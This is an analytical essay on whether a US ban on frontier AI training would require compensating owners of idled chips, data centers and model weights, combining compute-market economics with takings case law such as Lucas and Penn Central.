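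Anthropic's figures show how a lab uses compute, but not how much of it the lab owns. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company made only $482 million of capital investments in the same six months because it rents nearly all its chips. Much of the idled hardware would therefore belong to the companies that rent it to Anthropic.

### From training to inference

During training, all the chips must combine their corrections to the weights before each new round, so one slow connection can delay thousands of chips.

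For inference, the operator loads a complete copy of the model onto each group of chips, and each group serves its own users. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for a model of 500 billion weights at one byte each. The largest models need several servers or a whole rack. Different copies exchange little data, so the links inside a server or rack stay useful, but the network joining thousands of servers becomes mostly unnecessary. That network is perhaps a tenth of a large cluster's hardware cost.

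Memory matters more in inference than in most training. For each new token, or fragment of text, that a model writes, the chips must read the model's weights from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so one that holds 70 billion bytes of weights can make at most 48 passes through them each second. Operators can handle many users' requests in each pass, but every open conversation also takes up memory. A chip with fast arithmetic and little memory would therefore be poorly suited to conversion from training to inference. Recent chips have plenty of memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% in 2026.

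Modern training already includes a great deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards success at tasks, the chips spend much of their time producing answers for the developer's software to score. Denain and Wu therefore assume that chips reach only 5% to 20% of their peak arithmetic speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in the main training run. An owner who switched to selling inference would leave much of the arithmetic power bought for training unused, but that doesn't mean a lower income, since customers pay for tokens.

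Developers often put training clusters where power is cheap, far from large cities. The distance hardly matters to users, because a signal can cross the United States and return in less than a tenth of a second, while an answer takes several seconds to write. Reliability is a larger obstacle. Some training sites have little backup power because a training run that loses power can restart from its last saved copy, but a business that uses a model all day expects it to keep working. The owner may have to add generators and better outside connections, which could take months.

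Customers also use models unevenly through the day, while a training run keeps a cluster busy all night. Labs fill some of the quiet hours with work that can wait. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered half-price processing to customers willing to wait up to 24 hours for results. A realistic estimate of a converted cluster's income would account for those discounts and some idle hours.

Conversion time depends mainly on the owner's software. A lab that already serves customers on the same type of chip could switch a server over in hours or days. Anthropic has software that assigns jobs among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which it says took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). An owner without similar software would do better to rent its cluster to a company that has it.

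### Serving existing models

For most idled clusters, serving existing models is the most valuable lawful use. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion and that serving its customers cost $2.4 billion. That is nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. The margin also has to pay for research, but a ban would remove much of that expense.

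Government lawyers would point to signs that labs are short of chips. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short notice in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multiyear contracts. This is good evidence of scarcity, but it doesn't show how much of the demand comes from customers. Anthropic also needs chips for research, and a ban that stopped the research would relieve part of the shortage.

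An owner with no model of its own could serve an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best of these have trailed the leading closed models by about four months since January 2026. But anyone else with chips can serve the same model, so the owner would be selling a commodity.

A ban could add to a closed model's value by extending its working life by years, since no new frontier model would make it obsolete. But it would also give lawful rivals time to match the best existing models, and prices would fall as they did. Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice. Even without a ban, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan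 (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

### Narrow models and scientific simulation

Chips idled by the ban could train narrow models, which is almost the same work as frontier training, but most narrow models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations to train. The cluster of 20,000 H100s in the earlier examples could repeat that training in about six minutes.

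Some narrow projects are much larger. Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA, took about 2 × 10^24 operations, or three days on the same cluster, and would need an exemption under the MIRI draft. Tesla said in early 2025 that it had about 50,000 H100s in Texas for training its driving software. Meta and Google train large systems that choose advertisements and posts, from which they earn most of their revenue. These companies could use many of their own idled chips for such work. A start-up built around frontier training has no advertising business to switch to, and would have to find a buyer among the few firms that have such a business.

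Scientific simulation depends on 64-bit arithmetic, known as double precision, which chipmakers have been cutting back. Programs that model the climate, a nuclear weapon or the flow of air over a wing usually use it because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI can use much less precise arithmetic, in 16, 8 or even 4 bits. An H100 can do up to 67 trillion double-precision operations a second. The B300, a newer Nvidia chip that is far faster at AI, can do a little over one trillion.

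A cluster of 20,000 H100s would have a theoretical peak of about 1.3 × 10^18 double-precision operations a second, comparable with the fastest government supercomputers. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with 14,400 H100s, ranked third in the world in November 2023. A cluster of 20,000 B300s would reach about 2% of the 20,000-H100 cluster's peak, and Google's AI chips have no double-precision hardware. Software can imitate double precision by combining many lower-precision calculations, but this works better for some programs than others.

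Even the owner of a suitable cluster would struggle to earn enough from simulation. Governments have paid around $600 million for their largest supercomputers, while Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. Laboratories and universities would welcome cheap computing time, but their budgets couldn't replace a frontier lab's.

### Rental, resale and age

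An owner who can't use a cluster profitably can rent it out. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built one of the largest, the Colossus 1 data center, to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. It then agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to clawdbytes (2026), a site that summarizes AI research. Forlini puts the total value of the agreements between the two companies at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The government would cite the rental as proof that a training cluster has a market beyond its builder. The owner would reply that the tenant is another frontier lab, which may want the chips for work a ban would forbid.

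Prices for smaller rentals are easier to find, though the measures disagree. In mid-October 2026, an index of transactions put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was 29% higher at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied hourly prices for late November of $9.52 for a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, and $10.85 for a B300. Implied and advertised prices are weaker evidence than completed rentals, and a price for a few chips may not hold for 20,000.

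An H100 rented around the clock at $2.74 an hour would bring in about $24,000 a year before electricity, staff, space and idle time. Scher and colleagues' estimate for 16 chips works out to a purchase price of about $31,000 per chip in 2025. Resale prices are harder to find because dealers negotiate most large sales of used servers privately. An appraiser would probably start with rents and estimate how many more years a chip could be rented out.

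In their 2025 accounts, Microsoft and Alphabet assumed that servers last six years, and Meta assumed five and a half. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five that year, citing the speed of change in AI. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two or three years would be more realistic. Customers still paid $2.74 an hour to use an H100 four years after its release, which partly counters his argument. But an accounting schedule only spreads a past cost over time. A chip can be worth more or less than its book value, and an appraiser would want evidence of what it could earn.

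A ban might lengthen the useful life of existing chips. They lose value largely because better ones replace them, and chipmakers would have less reason to hurry if their biggest customers stopped competing to train larger models.

### If everyone switches at once

Today's chip rents reflect competition among frontier labs. A ban would remove much of that demand and, in the same months, make the labs' idled chips available for other work. An appraisal that multiplied the current rental price by the number of idled chips would therefore overstate what their owners could earn.

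The size of this glut can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI believes that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they used half, and 70% of that went to research, a ban that idled all their research would release 35% of the world total. The supply available for everything else would rise from 65% to 100% of the total, an increase of 54%. The developers' share has probably grown since 2025, which would make the increase larger. The increase would be much smaller if the ban idled only final training runs.

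How far rents would fall depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices, which economists call the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, a price cut of 1% leads buyers to use about 1% more. If the elasticity, *e*, is constant and nothing else changes, then:

New price ÷ old price = (new supply ÷ old supply)^(−1/*e*)

A 54% increase in supply would lower the price by about 19% if *e* is 2, by 35% if it is 1, and by 58% if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the right value for a market this new. In November 2026 customers used 79% more paid tokens than in October, at an average price 39% lower, and spent 8% more in total, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Taken at face value, those figures imply an elasticity slightly above 1, but one month is weak evidence because demand was also growing for other reasons.

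Low prices might not drive many chips out of the market. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, which costs about 12 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Once the owner has paid for the chip, almost any rent above running costs is better than switching it off. Labs that rent chips would be in the same position. Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion of compute contracts in its original filing. It would owe that money whether or not it used the chips, so subletting them at a loss would be better than leaving them idle.

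The best argument against a lasting glut is that the market is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the market adds 54% to its supply every five or six months anyway, and so far buyers have taken it. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A ban would presumably also lead labs and cloud companies to order fewer new chips, leaving more of the future demand for the chips already installed.

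Two things could weaken this argument. Some of the growth in demand comes from new models that can do work earlier ones couldn't, and a ban would stop most of those. Chips are also becoming more productive at inference. Over the same year, capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold, so even strong growth in token use might need fewer chips than expected. A reasonable forecast is that rents would fall sharply after a sudden ban, then partly recover over months or a few years. An owner whose chips have three years of useful life left could lose a large part of their remaining earnings while rents are low.

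The closest historical example is the end of Ethereum mining. Ethereum, a digital currency, used to pay people to run a calculation on graphics cards. On September 15, 2022, it switched to a system that needed no mining, and millions of cards lost their most profitable use at once. The network had been paying miners about 13,000 ether a day, worth around $20 million. Ethereum Classic, the largest alternative for the same cards, paid roughly $0.6 million a day, or 3% as much. So many miners moved to it that its computing power more than tripled within about a day. Because miners shared a fixed reward, each card's earnings fell by more than two-thirds, and many miners could no longer cover their electricity costs.

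The cards kept some value because they could still run games. A used GeForce RTX 3080, which Nvidia had launched at $699, sold for well over $1,000 in early 2022 and for about half that by the autumn. The end of mining was only one cause of the drop. The price of ether had collapsed, a chip shortage was easing, Nvidia was about to release faster cards, and miners had known for years that mining would end.

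An AI ban should lower prices less than the end of Ethereum mining did. Ethereum miners could move only to other mining worth a few percent of what they had lost, whereas inference already uses a large part of the world's AI compute and has been growing quickly. An owner could still cite the Ethereum example to show that a chip can work perfectly and earn almost nothing.

### The site without its chips

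Bitcoin, unlike Ethereum, still depends on mining, but its miners use chips that can do only one calculation and are useless for AI. But the miners' sites proved very valuable because they had large grid connections that a new data center might wait years to get.

In June 2024 the mining company Core Scientific agreed to convert about 200 megawatts of its capacity for CoreWeave, a cloud company that had started as an Ethereum miner. The contracts were to bring in about $3.5 billion over 12 years. By early 2025 the two companies had expanded the plan to about 590 megawatts and $10.2 billion, or about $1.4 million a year per megawatt. CoreWeave supplied the AI chips. Another miner, IREN, signed a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft in November 2025 and agreed to buy $5.8 billion of chips and other equipment to fulfill it.

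Converting bitcoin mines for AI took substantial construction. A bitcoin mine can be little more than a shed with fans, and its owner can switch it off when power is expensive. An AI tenant wants liquid cooling, backup power and fast fiber connections. Work at one Core Scientific site in Denton, Texas, ran months late. A purpose-built AI campus already has most of the infrastructure an AI tenant wants, so it would be easier to adapt for ordinary cloud computing or for a new tenant's permitted AI work.

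The mining sites support the government's claim that power has value, but they are weaker evidence of the price it would fetch after a ban. They became valuable because AI companies, including ones that train frontier models, urgently needed electricity. If a ban reduced that demand, a campus owner would have to seek ordinary cloud customers or factories, and the owner of a remote site built for a gigawatt might find nobody who needed that much. An owner with gas turbines on site could instead sell power to the grid, if the campus's permits and grid connection allowed it.

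The site is also the smaller part of the investment. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost. On a $38 billion campus, that would leave less than $8 billion for everything else. Even if the owners sold the land, buildings and grid connection for what they cost, they would recover only about a fifth of what they had spent.

### Limits on deployment, post-training and research

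These estimates all assume that owners may keep running existing models. A ban that also forbade deployment of the leading general models, as the Sanders-Casar bill might, would remove the most valuable remaining use, and cloud customers could no longer rent chips to run those models. Owners would still have narrow models, simulation, any weaker general models that stayed lawful, and the site. With many owners competing for that limited work, the market could look much more like the one for graphics cards after Ethereum mining ended.

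Limits on post-training would do less immediate damage. The 20,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^23 operations in about three and a half hours, so a lab could make modest corrections but couldn't run the long reinforcement learning that now makes up much of a model's development. A complete prohibition on post-training would stop the lab from correcting a dangerous fault, teaching the model to use new software, or adapting it for a hospital or bank. The model would still run, but each year customers would have less reason to pay for it.

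A research ban would mainly stop the experiments that use most of a lab's compute. It could also forbid work on making existing models cheaper to run, if the law treated better algorithms as progress toward superintelligence. Some inference would stop as well, because researchers use coding agents that run on finished models, and much of the agents' work is meant to build better ones. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026.

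Enforcement is harder because the same chips can run existing models or train new ones. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would first determine which the chips are doing. An inspector who found only inference would still need to know whether the answers were going to a customer or into the next model's training data. A regulator that wanted a simpler check might order owners to disconnect the fast links between servers. That would make large training runs impractical and leave most smaller models unaffected, but a model too large for one server would run badly or not at all.

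## Testing for a total taking

Idled chips that can still serve customers have lost only part of their value, however far rents fall. To avoid the Penn Central test, an owner has to find an asset that the ban leaves with no worthwhile use, then persuade a court that the total-taking rule covers that kind of asset. Persuading the court may be harder, because the rule comes from a case about beachfront land.

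### Two lots on the Isle of Palms

David Lucas, the developer in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), paid $975,000 in 1986 for two lots on a barrier island near Charleston. He planned to build houses there, as his neighbors had done, and the law then allowed it. In 1988 South Carolina banned habitable buildings on his stretch of coast, so he could build little more than a narrow walkway or a small deck. A trial court found the lots "valueless" and awarded him about $1.2 million. The state's highest court reversed, reasoning that the state did not have to compensate owners for restrictions that prevented serious harm to the public.

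Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, disagreed and held that when a regulation "denies all economically beneficial or productive use of land," the government must pay, without courts weighing the public interest. He admitted that the Court had never explained this rule, but suggested two reasons for it. To the owner, losing every productive use is much like losing the land. And a law that forces owners to leave land idle may be a way for the government to get a public benefit, such as a nature reserve, without paying for it. The first reason applies to a data center as well as to a beach, but the second fits an AI ban less well because the government gets no use out of an idle cluster.

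Scalia conceded in a footnote that the rule is less precise than it sounds, because it doesn't settle the denominator. If a developer must leave 90% of a rural tract in its natural state, a court could find a total loss of that 90% or a partial loss of the whole tract. Scalia didn't choose between them, and didn't need to, because Lucas owned the lots outright and the trial court had found each of them worthless. South Carolina hadn't challenged that finding in time. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed only with the result, called the finding "curious," and Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in dissent that neighbors might pay something for the lots even without houses on them.

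In another footnote, Scalia addressed Justice John Paul Stevens's objection that an owner who loses 95% of a property's value might get nothing, while an owner who loses all of it would recover in full. Scalia answered that the first owner could still sue under the Penn Central test, and that takings law has other sharp cutoffs. For example, someone whose land the state takes for a highway recovers its full value, while a neighbor whose land falls to 5% of its former value because of the highway recovers nothing. The existence of similar cutoffs doesn't make this one fair. Losing the last 5% of value could add more to an AI firm's compensation than losing the first 95%.

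### No use and little value

Scalia wrote about land with no beneficial use, but the trial court had found that the land had no value. The two conditions usually occur together, but not when an owner has one modest use left, or may sell a thing but not use it.

In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the state would not let Anthony Palazzolo fill the salt marsh that made up most of his roughly 18 acres by a coastal pond. He claimed $3.15 million, the value he put on a subdivision of 74 lots. The state would still have let him build a house on the dry part, which was worth $200,000 for that purpose. On those figures he had lost about 94%. Kennedy, writing for the Supreme Court, held that this was not a total taking, because letting an owner build a substantial house does not leave the land "economically idle." He added that a state can't escape the rule by leaving the owner "a token interest."

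The Federal Circuit later treated a 99.4% loss as total in *Lost Tree Village*, so the boundary seems to lie somewhere above 94%, though neither court set a percentage. An owner whose loss fell between those figures would do better to argue that no one would bother with the remaining use than to argue over the exact percentage lost.

Courts also disagree about whether an owner must lose all use or all value, as *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of Lucas* (Brown and Merriam, 2017) explains. Some judges rely on *Tahoe-Sierra*, where the Supreme Court described the rule as requiring a complete elimination of value. Others ask whether any economically viable use remains. Brown and Merriam point out that if any remaining value defeated a claim, hardly anyone could win, because a speculator will usually pay something for land that nobody may use, in the hope that the law will change.

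The value of that hope varies among AI assets. A speculator can hold a marsh for thirty years, but a chip that nobody may run becomes obsolete in a few, so its price would soon approach scrap value. Weights don't wear out, and storing them costs almost nothing. If the ban also stopped everyone else from training a better model, a model locked away today might still be near the frontier when the ban ended. The government could argue that even a model nobody may run has kept some real value. That argument would be weak if the law were meant to be permanent, and would fail if the owner had to delete the weights.

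### The nuisance exception

The government owes no compensation, even for a total loss, if the owner never had a right to the forbidden use. In *McCutchen*, the limit on the owners' title came from an older federal statute. In *Lucas*, Scalia was mainly concerned with nuisance, the state law that lets neighbors or the government stop a use of property that seriously harms others. He gave the example of a company ordered to remove a nuclear power plant that turns out to sit on an earthquake fault. The order might destroy the only productive use of the site, but the company would have no claim.

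The power plant example helps a government defending an AI ban, because nobody knew about the danger when the company built the plant. Scalia accepted that changed circumstances or new knowledge can make a once-permissible use unlawful. Government lawyers would argue that research on the dangers of advanced AI is new knowledge of this kind.

Scalia refused to let a legislature avoid payment merely by declaring a use harmful, since that would test only whether it had "a stupid staff." The government must show, with evidence, that a court could already have stopped the use under existing law. Relevant facts include how serious the harm is, how valuable the activity is to society, and how easily either side could avoid the harm. If other owners in the same position may continue the use, that counts against the government. This could make the Sanders-Casar bill harder to defend, because it would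 let a chartered company build advanced systems that other companies could not.

A limit on training computation has a similar weakness, because it covers many models that no court would call a nuisance if it considered them individually. The government would have a stronger case with evidence about a particular model, such as tests in which the model gave usable help with a biological weapon. The government could also cite a footnote in which Scalia preserved the old rule that officials may destroy property to stop a fire or "other grave threats." Courts have usually applied that rule to immediate emergencies, so it would fit a model that had already escaped its developer's control better than one that might enable a more dangerous successor.

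Both owners and governments have won under this exception. On remand in *Lucas*, South Carolina's highest court found no existing principle that barred the houses, and the state later bought the lots. Palazzolo lost in 2005, after a Rhode Island judge found that his subdivision would have been a public nuisance because of the pollution it would have caused in the pond.

Justice Kennedy would have given governments more freedom to regulate. In his separate opinion in *Lucas*, which no other justice joined, he called nuisance law too narrow a basis for regulating a complex society. He would have asked what owners could reasonably expect in light of the whole legal tradition.

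### Does the rule cover chips and models?

The U.S. Supreme Court created a further obstacle in *Lucas* by contrasting land with personal property. Citing the eagle-feather case, *Andrus*, Scalia wrote that because states have traditionally had a high degree of control over commercial dealings, the owner of personal property ought to know that a new regulation "might even render his property economically worthless." A broad reading of this passage would defeat a total-taking claim over any chip or model.

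Owners can respond that the remark wasn't necessary to decide a case about land, so it doesn't bind later courts. Scalia also qualified it by adding "at least" if the property's only productive use is "sale or manufacture for sale." A chipmaker's unsold stock fits that description. A firm that runs its own chips in its own building is using them as equipment, much as a factory owner uses a lathe, and can argue that the warning doesn't cover it.

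The raisin case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), did not resolve the matter. The Ninth Circuit had ruled against the Hornes partly because it thought personal property receives less protection than land, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. But Roberts distinguished *Lucas* as a case about regulation rather than appropriation, writing that people don't expect the government to carry off their property, whatever they should expect from regulation. *Horne* therefore protects owners from seizure but does not overturn Scalia's warning in *Lucas* about regulation.

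The fullest debate between judges came in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit tobacco case that Musser mentions. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of amount, and let the state publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. The companies argued that the total-taking rule should apply because publication would destroy the entire value of their secret formulas. Judge Torruella was "uncomfortable" applying a rule about land to trade secrets, and cited Scalia's warning. He thought such rules were only shortcuts to a result that the Penn Central test would also reach in an extreme case. He applied that test's three factors and found a taking.

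Judge Bruce Selya, the other member of the majority, would have given the total-taking approach much more weight. He called the line between land and other property "a crude boundary with no compelling basis in the law." He reasoned that ten acres in Manhattan are worth more than ten in rural Maine because more people will pay for access, and that a secret cigarette formula is worth more than a secret prune juice recipe for the same reason. Owners of both kinds of property depend on the power to keep others out. Judge Kermit Lipez dissented because the state might publish only a few harmful ingredients, so the court produced no majority on whether the rule covers trade secrets.

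An AI developer would cite Selya, but his reasoning doesn't quite fit its complaint. Massachusetts was going to reveal the formulas, whereas a developer barred from running its model can still keep others from getting the weights. Torruella thought that a loss of value alone would probably not be enough, and stressed that publication would extinguish the property right itself. On his view, a developer ordered to delete its weights would have a stronger case than one ordered to stop running them.

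Later decisions have not settled the dispute. In *Maryland Shall Issue*, the Fourth Circuit refused to apply the total-taking rule to rapid-fire devices because they were not land. By contrast, a few months after *Lucas*, the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken President Nixon's papers, and it saw no good reason to reserve automatic rules for real estate. That case concerned physical possession, so it supports an AI firm only by analogy. The Federal Circuit has been fairly open to such claims. In *A&D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014), car dealers sued over franchises they had lost in the federal rescue of General Motors and Chrysler. The court discussed the total-taking rule alongside the *Penn Central* test and did not dismiss the claim on the ground that a franchise isn't land.

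The First Circuit considered the rule again in 2024, when gun owners challenged Rhode Island's ban on magazines holding more than ten rounds. It stated the total-taking rule as one about "property" rather than land, which might suggest that the rule covers goods. But the gun owners had not argued that they had lost all use of their magazines, and the court said they could not have argued it, because they could modify the magazines to hold fewer rounds, sell them to a licensed dealer or someone in another state, or move them out of Rhode Island. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ocean State Tactical, LLC v. Rhode Island* (2025).

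The Supreme Court may abandon the *Lucas* rule before extending it. *The Total Takings Myth* (Blais 2017) argues that the Court should do so because lower courts can't apply the rule without distorting words such as "all." Blais also observes that the Court has rarely required payment for restrictions on personal property that stop short of appropriation. An AI firm that relied only on *Lucas* would be taking a considerable risk, so a careful lawyer would also plead a *Penn Central* claim.

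### What a 1.6% success rate means

Brown and Merriam searched two legal databases for every state and federal case that had cited *Lucas* by March 2017. They identified more than 1,700 cases. Courts found a total taking in 27 or 28 of them (the article gives both figures), or about 1.6%.

This count is good evidence that total takings are rare, since courts nationwide found roughly one a year. But it is poor evidence of an owner's odds of winning such a claim, because the 1,700 cases include every decision that cited *Lucas* for any reason. Some of those owners were relying on the Penn Central test, and some judges were discussing procedure. The success rate among owners who claimed a total taking must be higher, though nobody can calculate it from these numbers. The figure also isn't comparable with Pomeroy's count of Penn Central appeals, which included only cases decided on the merits.

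The study also misses claims that the parties settled and laws that legislatures softened to avoid paying. South Carolina began offering special building permits in 1990, while Lucas's case was still in the state courts.

Some of the wins would be hard to repeat. Several came from orders closing apartments or bars for up to a year because of drug dealing, and Brown and Merriam doubt that such claims have much future now that, under *Tahoe-Sierra*, courts apply the Penn Central test to temporary restrictions. In 2018 the Federal Circuit reversed another win, over a terminal at a Dallas airport. Eight of the successful cases involved private agreements, such as leases or development plans, that helped narrow the denominator. That pattern is more useful to an AI firm than the percentage, because it suggests that contracts made before a dispute can influence which property a court examines.

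### Four assets

A total-taking claim over a general-purpose chip would almost certainly fail if inference stayed lawful. Even after the steepest fall in rent calculated earlier, an H100 would earn about $1.15 an hour, more than nine times the cost of its electricity. The owner might never recover the purchase price, but renting out the chip at that margin is still an economically beneficial use, so a court would move on to the Penn Central test.

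The owner of a half-built campus can invoke the total-taking rule even if the rule covers only land, because the campus is land. But the claim would probably fail on the facts. Most proposals would let the owner finish the buildings for permitted AI or ordinary computing, and the site would usually keep some value for a factory or a warehouse. The owner would have to show that no lawful use was worth the cost of completing the work.

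The Ohio Supreme Court's decision in *State ex rel. R.T.G. v. State* (2002) offers some support. The state had declared most of a company's 500 acres unsuitable for mining. The company could still mine coal on about 100 acres, but that coal was not worth extracting without the rest. The court left that coal out of the denominator and found a total taking. It relied on Ohio's law of mineral rights, which a data center owner can't use, but its practical point that permission to do something at a loss is not much of a use is sound. S. 4214, which would freeze construction, would leave a stronger claim than the other proposals, but a court might treat the moratorium as a temporary pause and so refuse to apply the total-taking rule.

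A released model that the developer may keep running is the weakest of the four candidates for a total taking. Customers already pay Anthropic far more to use finished models than Anthropic spends running them. A ban on further training might make such a model less attractive over time, but the developer would earn income from it for years first.

An owner can put a chip to other work or lease a campus to another tenant, but an unreleased model may have no lawful use. Suppose a lab spends $800 million training a model and finishes a month before the ban takes effect. Under the MIRI draft, the lab could probably run it as an existing model. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, if the model displayed even one precursor trait, the lab could not run it, sell it or keep it. Because the weights do only what the law forbids, the lab would have a separate trade secret, developed at a known cost, with no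 productive use left. The gun owners in Rhode Island lost because they could sell or modify their magazines, but this lab could not sell or modify its model.

The government would first argue that the weights are the kind of commercial personal property Scalia had in mind. The lab could reply that it never meant to sell the weights, only the model's answers. That reply rests on a fair reading of Scalia's parenthetical, but a judge might think that selling answers is a commercial dealing too.

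Next, the government would propose a wider denominator, such as all of the lab's trade secrets. If the law let the lab remove the forbidden trait by retraining, the lab's position would resemble that of the gun owners after all. The strength of this argument depends on whether the retraining works. If the model lost its ability to write software along with its ability to automate research, the lab might have little left to sell.

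The government would also argue that the banned models are dangerous. Justice David Souter, in a separate statement in *Lucas*, found it hard to imagine property that could be used only to create a nuisance, because nuisance law normally stops a particular activity and leaves the owner with others. A model capable of little except designing pathogens might be such property. A general model banned because it speeds up AI research is a much less convincing example, since most of its customers would use it for harmless work.

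A judge who wanted to avoid ruling on personal property could follow Torruella and decide the case under the Penn Central test. The lab might still win, because a complete loss weighs heavily under that test too.

### If the chips must be powered off

Neither the MIRI draft nor the Sanders-Casar bill would shut down chips in general, but a government that couldn't tell training from inference might do so. The owner of a chip that nobody may run would be in much the same position as Lucas with his lots, keeping title but having no way to use the property. That loss is total if the test is use. If the test is value, the government could point to any buyer, such as a foreign company or someone betting on repeal, as evidence that the chip is still worth something, unless the law also banned exports and transfers.

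The government would describe a shutdown as temporary, as the planners did at Lake Tahoe. The owner would have a better answer than the landowners there, because idle chips lose their usefulness in a way that idle land does not. A three-year shutdown would use up half the life of a server that its owner expected to last six years.

A wartime case would be harder for an AI firm to answer. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines it considered nonessential to close, hoping the miners would go to work mining copper and other metals the military needed. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners nothing, because it had not occupied the mines or used their equipment. The firm could reply that the Court emphasized the demands of war and decided the case long before *Lucas*. It could add that the gold was still in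 the ground when the order ended.

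## Calculating the economic impact

Most owners of idled compute will have lost only part of its value, and in court they will have to prove how much. Each side will hire economists, whose estimates may be very far apart. In *Anaheim Gardens v. United States* (2025), which went to trial over five apartment complexes, the owners' experts put the losses from two federal housing laws at between 92% and more than 100%, while the government's expert put them at between 5.9% and 27.4%. Much of the gap came from differences in the experts' methods. Judge Tapp complained of "wildly different measurements" and sided with the government's expert, and the owners lost.

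### Market value with and without the rule

The usual measure is the change in fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Florida Rock Industries v. United States*, the Federal Circuit (1994) applied it to 98 acres of wetland west of Miami. The company had bought the land in 1972 as part of a larger tract, for about $1,900 an acre. The Army Corps of Engineers later refused a permit to mine the limestone. The trial court found that the refusal had cut the land's value from $10,500 an acre to $500, a loss of about 95%.

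The trial court had disregarded evidence that people were paying far more than $500 an acre for similar land, because many of the buyers were speculators who knew little about wetlands law. The Federal Circuit thought this was a mistake, observing that "[d]ollars are fungible" and that a speculator's money is as good to a seller as anyone else's. Florida Rock had received offers of around $4,000 an acre, which would make the loss 62%. When the case went back, the trial court settled on a value of $2,822 an acre, a loss of 73.1%, and found a taking. It awarded $752,444, the difference in value over the 98 acres.

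An AI firm would therefore find it hard to dismiss an offer for its chips just because the buyer was betting on repeal. But the Federal Circuit assumed that buyers generally know what the law allows, and it let appraisers discard sales that look odd compared with the rest of the market. An offer from someone who planned to train a forbidden model in secret would be easy to exclude.

Unlike wetlands, chips lose value every month even without a ban, so comparing last year's price with this year's would include ordinary depreciation in the loss attributed to the ban. The expert has to compare the chips' actual value under the ban with an estimate of what they would have been worth on the same date without it.

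### Income over the life of the property

An owner that rents out its property may care less about the sale price than about the income. The leading cases come from federal programs of the 1960s that gave developers cheap 40-year mortgages to build low-income housing. The government controlled the rents while the mortgage lasted, but a developer could pay it off after 20 years and then charge market rents. As those dates approached, Congress feared the cheap housing would disappear and passed laws in 1988 and 1990 that restricted early repayment. It restored the right in 1996. By then many owners had gone several years without the higher rents they expected.

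One trial judge measured the loss a year at a time. He compared the return the program allowed, 6% of the owners' small original stake, with the 8.5% they could have earned on all the equity they had built up since. By that measure, the loss was between 90.5% and 97.7%. Judge Dyk, writing for the Federal Circuit in *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2007), rejected the method because it treated each year's income as a separate property, much as the Lake Tahoe landowners had tried to treat their 32 months. The same court had accepted a similar calculation, showing a 96% loss, for other owners in 2003, but the government had not challenged the method in that case.

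Dyk offered two replacements. A court can compare market values with and without the restriction on the day it began, or it can use income:

Share of income lost = present value of the income lost ÷ present value of all the income the property would have earned without the rule

The bottom line covers the property's entire remaining useful life. Present value discounts money due later because it is worth less than money in hand. At a discount rate of 12% a year, a dollar due in five years is worth about 57 cents today. Dyk thought neither method was inherently better, and said the trial court could consider other methods if they measured the effect on the whole property.

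The change of method decided the next case, *CCA Associates v. United States*. CCA Associates had to keep rents low at a New Orleans apartment complex for five extra years, which cost it more than $700,000. Its loss was 81.25% by the old method but 18% when measured against the remaining life of the property, so its claim failed. Moore (2011) followed Dyk's approach because it bound her panel, but she plainly disliked it. She warned that it would virtually eliminate claims for temporary restrictions if courts used it for ordinary land, and wrote that it applied only to cases under the two housing laws.

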